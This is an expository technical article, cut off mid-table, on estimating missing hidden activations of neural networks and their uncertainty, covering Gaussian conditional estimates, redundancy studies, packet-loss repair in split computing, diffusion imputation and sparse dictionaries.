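# Reconstructing Missing Internal Activations of Neural Networks, with Uncertainty Estimates

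## Hidden activations and the ways they go missing

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called hidden activations. Reconstructing missing activations means using the available ones to estimate those that were not recorded, received or kept, and stating how far off the estimates may be. The problem has no established field of its own. The relevant work comes from interpretability (the study of what trained networks compute internally), compressed sensing (the recovery of a signal from few measurements), the statistics of missing data, and split computing, in which two machines each run part of one network. Much of this work deals with complete activations or other kinds of data, so its results do not show how well a method would work on activations that are actually missing.

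### Layers, positions and coordinates

A neuron multiplies each of its incoming numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is one activation. A layer is a set of neurons that each do this with the same incoming numbers. Their activations form a list, or vector, which the next layer takes as its input. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed.

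Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, i.e. words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position in the text. For every position the network maintains a vector of d coordinates, the residual stream, and every layer updates this vector by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

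vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small stack of neurons) works on one position at a time. In models that generate text, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at position 40 depends only on tokens 1 to 40.

Each layer produces one vector of d coordinates per position, so the values for one input fill an array indexed by layer, position and coordinate. Image networks produce a similar array, with image locations instead of token positions. An individual coordinate seldom has its own meaning. Barez and colleagues describe how a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and how networks sometimes encode a concept as a direction across many coordinates. This helps reconstruction because a concept spread across many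 coordinates leaves traces in the observed ones.

The arrays are large. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last-layer vectors of just 32 tokens take up 262 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 coordinates per position. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the last layer alone would take 6.7 terabytes over 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each, so anyone who runs a model at scale has a strong reason not to store every activation.

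### One equation for all the gaps

Whatever is missing, the same equation describes what remains:

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the vector of activations of interest and y is the measurement. Each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one sum over the coordinates of x. When A only selects coordinates, x splits into an observed part x_O and a missing part x_M. To include whole layers or positions, we stack their vectors into one longer x. The table gives an example of each case with x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄).

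| What is missing | What the four numbers are | Rows of A | What y contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single coordinate | Four coordinates at one layer and position | (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) | x₁, x₃ and x₄ |
| A whole layer | Two coordinates at layer 1, then two at layer 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) | Layer 1 |
| A whole position | Two coordinates at position 1, then two at position 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) | Position 2 |
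| Everything except two weighted sums | Four coordinates at one layer and position | (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½) | Two sums, and no coordinate by itself |

In the last row, no coordinate is observed directly, but every coordinate affects y. The vectors (3, 1, −2, 4) and (1, 5, 0, 0) both give y = (3, −2), as do infinitely many others. Choosing among them requires some knowledge of what activations usually look like.

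*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company running a model for customers save a short fingerprint of each activation vector x, so that a checker can later confirm that the company ran the right model. The fingerprint is y = Px, where P is a random matrix with k rows and k is much smaller than d, the length of x. The experiments include k = 2, 8 and 32. With d = 4,096 and k = 32, there are 4,064 independent directions in which x could change without changing y. The company can also save fingerprints for only every J-th token, which leaves no record of the activations at the other tokens. The checker recomputes the full vector, applies the same P and measures the distance between the two fingerprints, so the check doesn't require reconstructing x from y.

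The noise term covers small errors such as rounding. For example, *DFTS2* (Dhondea, Cohen and Bajić, 2021) reduces each activation to 8 bits, or one of 256 levels, before one machine sends it to another.

### Why not run the network again?

An obvious objection to estimating missing activations is that anyone with the input and the weights can rerun the network and read off the exact values, because a trained network is a deterministic function of its input.

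The objection applies more widely to language models, because even the input may be recoverable from the hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states in standard transformers that generate text. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from those states one token at a time, from left to right. Given the first t − 1 tokens, it tries candidates for token t, computes the hidden state each would produce, and keeps the candidate whose state matches the recorded one. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), recovery has one correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

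Someone who has the weights and one complete layer should therefore recover the prompt and rerun the network to get the other layers, which would work better than estimating them statistically. But SIPIT needs the whole vector at every position of a layer, and the error in each vector must be less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on complete activations, and neither their theorem nor their algorithm covers logs that contain only a few coordinates or weighted sums.

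Even a rerun may not reproduce activations exactly. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and this order varies with the hardware and with how many other requests the machine is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the model Qwen-3-235B, with random sampling switched off, gave 80 different outputs. Ong and colleagues compared stored and recomputed activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 queries. The exponent, which gives a number's size as a power of two, agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest values in each vector but for 91.5% of all values, so small activations are less reproducible. Where a rerun is possible, it is still the baseline that other methods have to beat, and the noise term should include its discrepancies.

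Missing activations often cannot be recomputed, for example when a log kept only a sample of them and the input text is gone. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing complete hidden states in effect stores the user's words. If so, an operator who must delete those words has a reason to keep only part of the states.

A rerun can also be too expensive. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of interpretability tools for Google's open Gemma 2 models, stored about 17 pebibytes (19 petabytes) of activations from two of these models because regenerating them for each new training run would have cost more. Its successor for a newer family of models, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), involved about 110 petabytes of stored data.

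Activations can be lost in transmission in split computing, where a phone or drone runs a network's first few layers and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The server never receives the input image, so it cannot recompute activations lost in dropped packets, and waiting for them to be resent adds delay. Dhondea and colleagues simulate this packet loss with image classifiers and test several ways of repairing the gaps.

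A company may also withdraw a model whose weights it never released, leaving outside researchers with only the activations they saved while they had access.

Ablation looks similar arithmetically but is a different problem. A researcher deliberately replaces an activation with zero or some other value and observes how the output changes, to learn what the activation does. Choosing the replacement value is itself difficult, but the true value is available throughout and doesn't need to be inferred.

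### Uncertainty about a number that is not random

The network computed the missing activations deterministically, but we describe them with probabilities because the record is incomplete. Many inputs are compatible with the observed activations, and they produce different values for the missing ones.

Suppose we have complete activations for 1,000 reference texts. Coordinate 2 equals 5 in 500 of them and −1 in the other 500, so before any measurement of a new text, we consider the two values equally likely. This is the prior. We then learn from a log of the new text that coordinate 1 equals 2. Coordinate 1 has that value in 100 of the reference texts, and coordinate 2 equals 5 in 90 of those. The posterior, our conclusion after the measurement, is therefore 90% for 5 and 10% for −1. Coordinate 2 has one definite value for the new text, but we can't determine it from this log.

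The posterior in this example is a conditional distribution, the distribution of x_M given x_O. When the measurement consists of some coordinates without noise, its general form is

p(x_M | x_O) = p(x_O, x_M) / ∫ p(x_O, u) du

where u runs over all possible values of the missing part. Śmieja, Struski and colleagues (2018), in *Processing of missing data by neural networks*, describe it geometrically. All the points that agree with the observed coordinates form a flat slice through the space. One takes the density of the data, restricts it to that slice and rescales it so that the total is one again. Their work concerns missing inputs, such as a blanked-out square in an image of a handwritten digit, and not missing hidden activations. The construction carries over unchanged to activations if one has a density p for them, which is the hard part.

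Imputation means filling in what is missing, either with a single value or with a distribution over possible values. In the example above, the posterior mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4. This has merits as a single guess, but no reference text has that value, and reporting it alone leaves out the fact that there were two possibilities.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of imputation in general, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty remains because the observed values do not determine the missing ones. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, strong modeling assumptions or chance in the training of the imputation model. Aleatory uncertainty about activations does not imply that the network itself is random. Logging one more coordinate might remove this uncertainty, but adding reference texts will not. More texts help reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example,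 an estimate of 90% from 100 matching texts is less reliable than the same estimate from 100,000.

### Why a value is missing

The reason for a gap can itself carry information about the missing value. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Values are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to any activation, observed or missing. For example, a congested connection might drop packets regardless of what they contain. Losses that come in bursts can also qualify, because one loss may make the next more likely as long as neither depends on the content.

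Values are missing at random when their absence depends only on observed data. The name is misleading because the gaps can follow a strict pattern. For example, a log might always store coordinate 1, and store the rest of the vector every time coordinate 1 exceeds 5 but only one time in ten otherwise. Vectors with a small first coordinate are then heavily underrepresented among the complete records, so a plain average over those records would be wrong. But among vectors with the same first coordinate, the complete and incomplete ones do not differ systematically, so the complete records still give the correct conditional distribution of the rest given coordinate 1.

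Values are missing not at random when their absence depends on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for the observed ones. A log that keeps only the largest activations is the clearest case. In some of their experiments, Ong and colleagues saved the 128 largest values of the last layer, by magnitude, for every 32 new tokens. The finished TOPLOC record packs such values into a 258-byte code for a checker to compare with a rerun, so it is not a readable list. If the smallest saved value in a vector has magnitude 7, every unsaved coordinate lies between −7 and 7. An imputation method that ignores this bound may predict 12 for an unsaved coordinate. If it also learned only from the saved values, it will greatly overestimate the size of typical activations, and its error bars will be wrong too.

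Survey analysts usually have to guess why people left a question blank, and they cannot tell from the recorded answers whether "missing at random" holds. With activation logs, it is easier to find out why values are missing, because the selection rule is normally software that one can read. If the rule is "keep the 128 largest", the dropped coordinates can be no larger than the smallest one kept, and one can use this bound directly in the estimate.

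### Measuring the error

The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. In the example with coordinate 2, guessing 4.4 gives a mean squared error of 3.24 over the 100 matching texts, while guessing the likelier value, 5, gives 3.6. The posterior mean always minimizes the expected squared error, which is one reason so many methods return an average even when no real activation resembles it.

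Squared errors depend on the scale of the activations, so researchers often report the share of variance explained:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation vector, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Filling in the average every time scores 0, and a worse method scores below 0. In the example, the overall average of coordinate 2 is 2, which has a mean squared error of 9 on the matching texts, so the guess 4.4 explains 1 − 3.24/9, or 64%, of the variance there.

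A high explained-variance score can mislead when a few activations are huge. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation from a few learned directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, these explained 99.96% of the variance, but all except about 0.11% of that model's variance lies along one direction. The autoencoders missed 33% of this remainder, which hardly affects the score because it is only about 0.04% of the total variance. Leaving out the first token position removes the dominant direction in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, that direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it is still 99.7%.

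Delisle and Tan, who worked with complete activations, exposed the problem by recomputing the score without the dominant direction. Their remedy is to train the autoencoder on activations with that direction removed, then add it back to the reconstruction. When activations are missing, the observed coordinates can also inflate the score. A reconstruction normally copies them unchanged, so they have no error, and the score must be computed on the missing coordinates alone.

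## Predicting missing neurons from the ones observed

All neurons in a layer compute from the same inputs, so their activations tend to rise and fall together. When a log contains only some of these activations, we can use the correlations to predict the rest. The simplest methods fill every gap with a fixed number, without using the correlations.

### Filling in zero or the mean

Missing activations are commonly replaced with zero, partly because software that adds up whatever has arrived already treats an absent value as zero. This shifts what later layers compute. Suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies each of 100 activations by 0.1 and adds up the products. If each activation averages 0.5, the total averages 5. If 30 of the activations go missing and are replaced with zeros, the total averages only 3.5.

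*Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (Yi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proved that in a simple linear network the average output is proportional to the share of inputs present. The experiments test missing inputs, not missing hidden activations. In one, a model's estimate of a hospital patient's risk of death rose with the number of test results it received, although the researchers chose at random which results to include. Their remedy keeps the zeros and scales up the remaining values, which in our example means multiplying them by 100/70. On a diabetes task, the model with this scaling ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 92.8% of the time, up from 91.2%. Filling in the mean gave 91.2%.

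Zero is a good guess for a missing activation when most activations are zero. In *Error Resilient Collaborative Intelligence via Low-Rank Tensor Completion*, Bragilevsky and Bajić (2021) removed a random 30% of the data packets that carry a layer's activations in two image classifiers. Zero filling lowered accuracy only from 56.2% to 52.6% in VGG16, which produces sparse activations. In ResNet34, whose activations are not sparse, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 15.7%.

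The harm from losing values also depends on their size. *HALO* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10% packet loss in every layer of a compressed Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on math word problems fell from 71.6% to 44.4% with random losses, to 24.4% when the losses hit the largest activations, and only to 70.0% when they hit the smallest. The system reduces the harm by assigning less important neurons to the devices with unreliable connections, and doesn't reconstruct the lost values.

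Filling in each neuron's mean removes the shift, so the total in our example averages 5 again. But the guess is the same for every input. Suppose two neurons are near-copies of each other and the observed one is far above its average. Mean filling still sets the missing one to its average, a combination the network would never produce. The method's only error bar is the neuron's overall standard deviation, which doesn't shrink however many other neurons we observe.

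### The Gaussian estimate

To use the correlations, we compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix S from a set of complete reference activations. The entry of S for neurons i and j is the average of (x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j). We group the neurons into observed (O) and missing (M), which divides S into four blocks. S_OO holds the covariances among observed neurons, S_MM those among missing neurons, and S_MO those between the two groups. S_OM is the transpose of S_MO.

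Now assume that x follows a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, which μ and S determine completely. The conditional distribution of x_M given x_O is then also Gaussian, with

mean = μ_M + S_MO S_OO⁻¹ (x_O − μ_O)

covariance = S_MM − S_MO S_OO⁻¹ S_OM

*Gravitational-wave parameter estimation with gaps in LISA* (2019) uses the same result to fill gaps in a detector's data. To derive it, we predict x_M by μ_M + W(x_O − μ_O), where W is a matrix of weights, and call the error e. The covariance between e and x_O is S_MO − W S_OO, which is zero if W = S_MO S_OO⁻¹. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so observing x_O doesn't change e's mean of zero or its covariance. Multiplying out that covariance gives the second formula.

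In the first formula, x_O − μ_O is how far each observed neuron lies from its average. S_OO⁻¹ corrects for overlap among the observed neurons, so two near-copies don't count as two independent pieces of evidence. S_MO converts the result into a shift in the predicted values of the missing neurons. In the second formula, S_MM is the uncertainty about the missing neurons before the measurement, and the subtracted term is the part the observed neurons account for.

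If the log contains weighted sums, y = Ax + noise, the same argument gives μ + S Aᵀ (A S Aᵀ + N)⁻¹ (y − Aμ) as the estimate of x, where N is the covariance of the noise. The observed and missing neurons can be in different layers, and a later section covers linear maps between layers.

For example, suppose all means are 0 and all variances are 1. The missing neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with an observed neuron A, whose activation is 1.5. The estimate is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6.

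We then learn that neuron B, which correlates 0.6 with the missing neuron and 0.5 with neuron A, reads 0. The weights become

- for neuron A: (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.667
- for neuron B: (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.267

The new estimate is 0.667 × 1.5 + 0.267 × 0 = 1.0. It is lower than the previous estimate because neuron B is at its average, whereas the reading of 1.5 on neuron A had led us to expect 0.75 on neuron B. The variance is 1 − (0.667 × 0.8 + 0.267 × 0.6), or about 0.307, so the standard deviation is about 0.55 and a 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.1.

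The Gaussian variance depends only on which neurons we observe, not on their values. We use the observed values 1.5 and 0 to compute the estimate, but not the variance. If neuron B's value had been −6, which practically never happens under these assumptions, the estimate would have dropped to −0.6 and the variance would still be 0.307.

This is a weakness because real activations are often easier to predict for some inputs than for others. Suppose half of the reference texts are computer code, where neuron A predicts the missing neuron with an error variance of 0.01, and half are prose, where the error variance is 0.71. The average variance is 0.36, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.6 for every text. The true standard deviation is 0.1 for code and about 0.84 for prose, so the formula overstates the uncertainty for code and understates it for prose. A mixture of several Gaussians,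 covered in a later section, lets the variance change with the readings.

The estimate itself depends less on the data being Gaussian. *Robust Recovery of Missing Data in Electricity Distribution Systems* (2017) notes that for Gaussian data with known means and covariances, no other method has a lower mean squared error. For other data it is still the best linear estimate, although a nonlinear method may do better.

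### Learning the covariance from limited data

In practice we have to estimate S, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for an activation vector with d = 4,096 coordinates. With 1,000 reference vectors and 2,000 observed neurons, the estimate of S_OO has no inverse. Infinitely many sets of weights then reproduce the missing neuron perfectly on the reference data, so the apparent error is zero even though the same weights may predict badly on new inputs.

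Having more vectors than neurons isn't enough either. Suppose the true error variance is 0.36, and we estimate the weights for 2,000 observed neurons from 4,000 independent Gaussian vectors. The covariance formula gives an error variance of about 0.18, because the weights partly fit the noise in the reference data. The mean squared error on new inputs is about 0.72, because the estimated weights are inaccurate, so the error bar is half as wide as it should be. With 200,000 vectors, the two figures are 0.356 and 0.364, and the problem nearly disappears. But activations at neighboring tokens resemble each other, so 200,000 tokens provide less information than 200,000 independent vectors.

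The usual remedy is regularization, which restrains the weights. Ridge regression does this by adding a small constant λ to each diagonal entry of S_OO before inverting it. If the observed neurons have a variance of only 0.0001 along some direction, the inverse without λ multiplies readings along that direction by 10,000, along with any error in the estimated covariances. Setting λ = 0.01 reduces this factor to 99. For a direction with a variance of 1, the factor only changes from 1 to 0.99.

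Ridge regression biases the estimates toward the mean. One can choose λ by testing several values on complete activations held out from the fit. The errors on these activations also give a more realistic error bar than the covariance formula, which treats S as known and so leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

### How much neurons overlap

Missing neurons can be predicted from the observed ones only if the observed neurons carry information about them. Two studies with complete activations from vision models tested how much of a layer's information a random subset of its neurons contains.

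Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, picked random subsets of neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of 30 pre-trained models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that only computes weighted sums of activations, on each subset and compared it with a probe trained on the full layer. They drew five subsets of each size, and the choice of neurons made little difference.

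The share of neurons a probe needed depended on the task and the width of the layer. In a ResNet50 with 2,048 neurons in this layer, a probe using 10% of them reached 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It needed 50% for CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, and 80% for a set of 102 kinds of flowers. When the researchers trained a ResNet50 with just 8 neurons in that layer, the probe needed about 90% of them. Drops in overall accuracy were concentrated in a few classes.

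Nanda and colleagues compared the accuracy of probes on random neurons with that of probes on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. When k was above about 20% of the layer's size, k random neurons did roughly as well as the top k components, which suggests that the random neurons capture most of the variation. They also did better than the same number of random weighted sums of the whole layer. This favors logging individual neurons over random weighted sums, although probe accuracy is indirect evidence about reconstruction.

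In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) used ridge regression (λ = 10⁻⁸) to predict the activations of the whole last hidden layer from random subsets of its neurons. They also deleted the layer's other neurons and measured the network's accuracy without retraining.

Above a certain size, a subset behaved like a complete network of the same width. That size was about 50 of 512 neurons for telling odd from even handwritten digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR100. At around the same sizes, the regression explained nearly all of the layer's variance. This variance includes that of the subset itself, which the regression can copy. But copying 100 of 512 neurons would explain only about a fifth of the variance, so the regression must have predicted the other 412 well too.

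The remaining errors were almost uncorrelated across neurons, so each missing neuron can have its own error bar without a large error covariance matrix. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer contains many noisy copies of the same features. The noise limits how accurately a missing neuron can be predicted. If each neuron equals a shared feature with variance 1 plus its own independent noise with variance 0.1, predicting a missing neuron from one observed copy leaves an error variance of 0.19, and predicting it from ten copies leaves 0.11. The error variance can't fall below 0.1, however many copies are observed.

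Copies appeared only in networks that classified all their training images correctly and were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, the errors stayed correlated. The result also failed for ResNet50, which still misclassified about 8% of its training images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Even when its last layer was widened to 8,192 neurons, a random half of them could not reconstruct all the relevant variation. Large language models don't predict their training text perfectly either, so they may well resemble the ImageNet network more than the CIFAR ones.

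### Accurate answers from a subset don't prove that the rest is recoverable

The probe results don't show that the missing neurons can be filled in. If neuron 1 alone determines the class and neuron 2 varies independently of it, then observing neuron 1 gives perfect accuracy but no information about neuron 2. Telling ten classes apart may take only a few directions in activation space, and accuracy on that task doesn't measure how well activations along the other directions can be predicted.

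Such directions exist in real models. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) examines CLIP and similar models, which represent images and texts as vectors in a common space. Removing certain "noise" directions from these vectors left ImageNet accuracy unchanged, while removing the same number of random directions generally lowered it. A record without the noise directions would support the same classifications, but the unchanged accuracy is no evidence that one could recover the missing components from that record.

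Text embeddings are vectors that summarize a whole passage, and how many of their dimensions can be removed without much loss depends on the task. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two models lost little classification accuracy when their embeddings were cut to 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the original number. Retrieval, which has to find the right passage among many similar ones, got steadily worse as dimensions were removed. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that Takeshita and colleagues found only minor losses in both tasks after removing a random half of the dimensions. None of these experiments tried to predict the removed values.

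Reconstruction requires more than retrieval because it must recover every direction in which the missing neurons vary. Only a test that hides some neurons and predicts them from the rest can show whether the observed neurons contain enough information to do this.

### Activations lost between a device and a server

The most direct tests on missing activations come from split computing with packet loss. A layer of an image network produces a stack of grids called channels, each with one activation per image location. In these tests, a packet usually contains one or more rows of a single channel. The server uses the packet numbers to identify the missing rows.

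Two of the repair methods, SiLRTC and HaLRTC, are general techniques for filling gaps in arrays. They assume that the complete array has low rank, meaning that it is a combination of a few basic patterns. For example, if the first row of a table is (2, 4), the second is (3, ?), and all rows are multiples of one pattern, then the missing entry is 6. Real activations fit such patterns only roughly, so both methods start from a crude guess and repeatedly weaken the less important patterns.

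The other two methods are linear. ALTeC predicts a missing packet as a weighted sum of its neighbors in the same channel and the packets at the same place in other channels. The weights must be learned beforehand from complete activations for each network and layer, so the method closely resembles the Gaussian mean with a restricted set of observed neurons.

Dhondea, Cohen and Bajić (2021), in *CALTeC*, avoid this training. To fill in a missing packet, their method

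1. finds the nearest packet that did arrive in the same channel,
2. looks for the channel that correlates best with the damaged one at that neighboring place,
3. fits a scale a and an offset b that turn the other channel's values there into those of the damaged channel, and
4. applies the same a and b to the other channel's values at the place of the gap.

If a whole channel is missing, CALTeC fills it with zeros.

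In the DFTS2 study, Dhondea and colleagues compared these methods on 882 images from ten ImageNet classes. They simulated bursts of packet loss that averaged one to seven packets, at overall loss rates of 1% to 30%, and gave every method the same damaged activations. The table shows the percentage of images that the server classified correctly at a 30% loss rate.

| Network | No loss | Zero filling | SiLRTC | HaLRTC | ALTeC | CALTeC |
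|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 85.4 | 34.1 | 57.4 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-18, later layer | 85.4 | 65.7 | 26.0 | 77.0 | 81.6 | 76.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 85.8 | 26.3 | 57.2 | 72.8 | 63.2 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.0 | 42.2 | 13.9 | 83.4 | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.3 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 71.6 | 65.1 |

No method is best in every case. SiLRTC is worse than zero filling in two of the five cases, although more iterations might have helped. At a loss rate of 10%, HaLRTC, ALTeC and CALTeC all come within four percentage points of the accuracy without loss. At 30% loss, a method for retouching damaged photographs, which uses only the surrounding values in the same channel, reached between 59% and 82% accuracy. Much of the recoverable information is therefore in nearby values in the same channel. Language-model activations are not arranged in a spatial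 grid, so these results may not carry over to them.

In an earlier comparison, which used random losses instead of bursts, Bragilevsky and Bajić found that repair helped much more on ResNet34 than on VGG16, whose activations are sparse. At 30% loss, the best method raised VGG16's accuracy only from 52.6% to 53.4%. On ResNet34 at the same loss, HaLRTC raised accuracy from 15.7% to 53.6%, and ALTeC raised it to 41.2%.

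HaLRTC is slow, however. For the earlier layer of ResNet-18, Dhondea and colleagues measured 243 milliseconds per iteration on an ordinary processor, or about 12 seconds for the 50 iterations they used. SiLRTC took 228 milliseconds per iteration. After several hours of training, CALTeC took 78 milliseconds in total and ALTeC took 31. HaLRTC's accuracy was close to zero when it was stopped after about as long as CALTeC takes. Only the linear methods are practical for a drone that needs an answer at once, though a researcher studying an old log can wait for a slower method.

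None of the four methods reports uncertainty for the values it fills in. Bragilevsky and Bajić give standard deviations, but these describe how much the classification accuracy varies between simulated loss patterns. CALTeC would be easy to extend, since the spread of its fitting errors at the neighboring packet could serve as a rough error bar. This error bar would probably be too narrow, because CALTeC picks the channel that fits best at that same packet.

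The classifier's confidence cannot replace an uncertainty estimate for the reconstructed values. In one example from the DFTS2 study, the server misclassified a picture of a meerkat when zeros replaced the missing values. After each of the five repairs, it classified the picture correctly with more than 93% confidence. The server computes that confidence as if the device had sent every filled-in value, so a wrong reconstruction could produce an equally confident wrong answer.

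### Newer methods for lost packets

Some recent work still doesn't reconstruct missing values. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) replaces them with zeros, at loss rates of up to 75%, and drops values in the same way during training so that the network can adapt.

Other methods train a neural network to predict the missing activations. *Sparse2comm* (2026), a system for 3D object detection by several cooperating agents, has a decoder that takes the surviving patches of activations, with placeholders for the lost ones, and outputs the complete set. Training minimizes the squared error, so the decoder learns to approximate the mean of the lost activations given the surviving ones, but it doesn't estimate their spread. Unlike the Gaussian formula, it can capture nonlinear relations.

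In *Lightweight Generative Image Semantic Communication over Packet Erasure Channels*, Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that such averages look blurry in the missing regions of an image. Their decoder restores the image instead of the activations and learns to produce plausible detail. That suits a human viewer, but it may be worse for someone who wants the true values, because invented detail hides the uncertainty that a blur would at least suggest.

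*Generative Feature Imputing* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs activations of an image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, when some are lost in transmission. A diffusion model turns random noise step by step into values that fit the activations that were received. An image classifier recognized 79% of the restored pictures when 10% of packets were lost, and about 72% when 48% were lost. The system also uses more transmission power for packets that matter for recognizing the object, so these results are not due to imputation alone.

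Huang and colleagues put all the channels for one small region of the image into the same packet. Losing a packet then damages one region and leaves the others intact, which suits their diffusion model. CALTeC could not repair this damage, because it needs another channel's values at the same place. The best way to divide the activations also depends on the network. *Feature Partitioning and Semantic Equalization for Intrinsic Robustness in Semantic Communication* (2025) found that transformers tolerate packet loss better when each packet carries separate channels, while convolutional image networks suffer badly if they lose an important channel.

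A diffusion model could provide the uncertainty estimates that the older methods lack. Each run starts from different noise, so repeated runs on the same received values give different reconstructions, and the spread of each reconstructed value estimates its uncertainty. Huang and colleagues evaluate image quality and classification accuracy, not this spread. One could test whether the spread matches the actual errors by hiding activations whose true values are known.

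## Recovering missing activations with a sparse dictionary

The Gaussian estimate applies the same weights to every input, even if neurons are related differently in code and in prose. With a sparse dictionary, we first infer which of many learned directions make up each activation vector, then use only those directions to fill in its missing coordinates.

The experiments on network activations in this section all use complete vectors and test how well sparse dictionaries describe them. Describing activations well is necessary for filling gaps well, but not sufficient.

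### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition as representing more features than a network has dimensions. A layer with d neurons has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than d features, some of their directions overlap. Measuring along one feature's direction then also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

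The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks by the AI company Anthropic. Overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at once. In an extreme case, two non-negative features f₁ and f₂ share one neuron that computes f₁ − f₂. If they are almost never active together, a reading of 3 means f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0, and a reading of −3 means the reverse. Shi and colleagues report that a nonlinear rule of this kind recovers nearly all the variance of both features as they become rarer, while every linear rule leaves at least half of it unexplained.

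For a whole layer, the hypothesis is

x ≈ Dz

where each of the n columns of D is an atom, n is usually larger than d, and the sparse code z has only a few non-zero weights. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn D from many complete activation vectors. The fit is only approximate. In Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a standard SAE with 4,096 atoms, 64 of them active at a time, describes a 512-coordinate layer of the small language model Pythia-70M with a relative error of 0.34, so about 12% of the squared length of the activations is missing from the reconstruction. A later section asks how much of such error no dictionary can remove.

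Because there are more atoms than coordinates, even a complete vector x has infinitely many codes, and we have to assume sparsity to choose one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colors. Red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of all three cancel out. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) are therefore represented by the same point. If we assume that a color mixes at most two of the three, dark red is the only possible answer, which is wrong if the color was actually salmon.

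### Filling the gaps

To fill in missing activations, we

1. split the rows of D into D_O, the rows for the observed coordinates, and D_M, the rows for the missing ones,
2. find the sparsest z for which D_O z is close to x_O, and
3. compute D_M z and use it as the estimate of x_M.

Most dictionaries come with a constant offset. We subtract its observed part before step 2 and add its missing part after step 3.

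People were using sparse dictionaries to repair damaged images before they applied them to neural networks. *Learning from Incomplete Features by Simultaneous Training of Neural Networks* (Caiafa, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same split of D for classifiers whose input data have gaps. Its tests used synthetic data and standard benchmarks, not hidden activations.

A small example shows how the method works and how it fails. An activation vector has four coordinates, and we observe only the first and third. The dictionary has four atoms.

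| Atom | All four coordinates | Observed part (coordinates 1 and 3) | Missing part (coordinates 2 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

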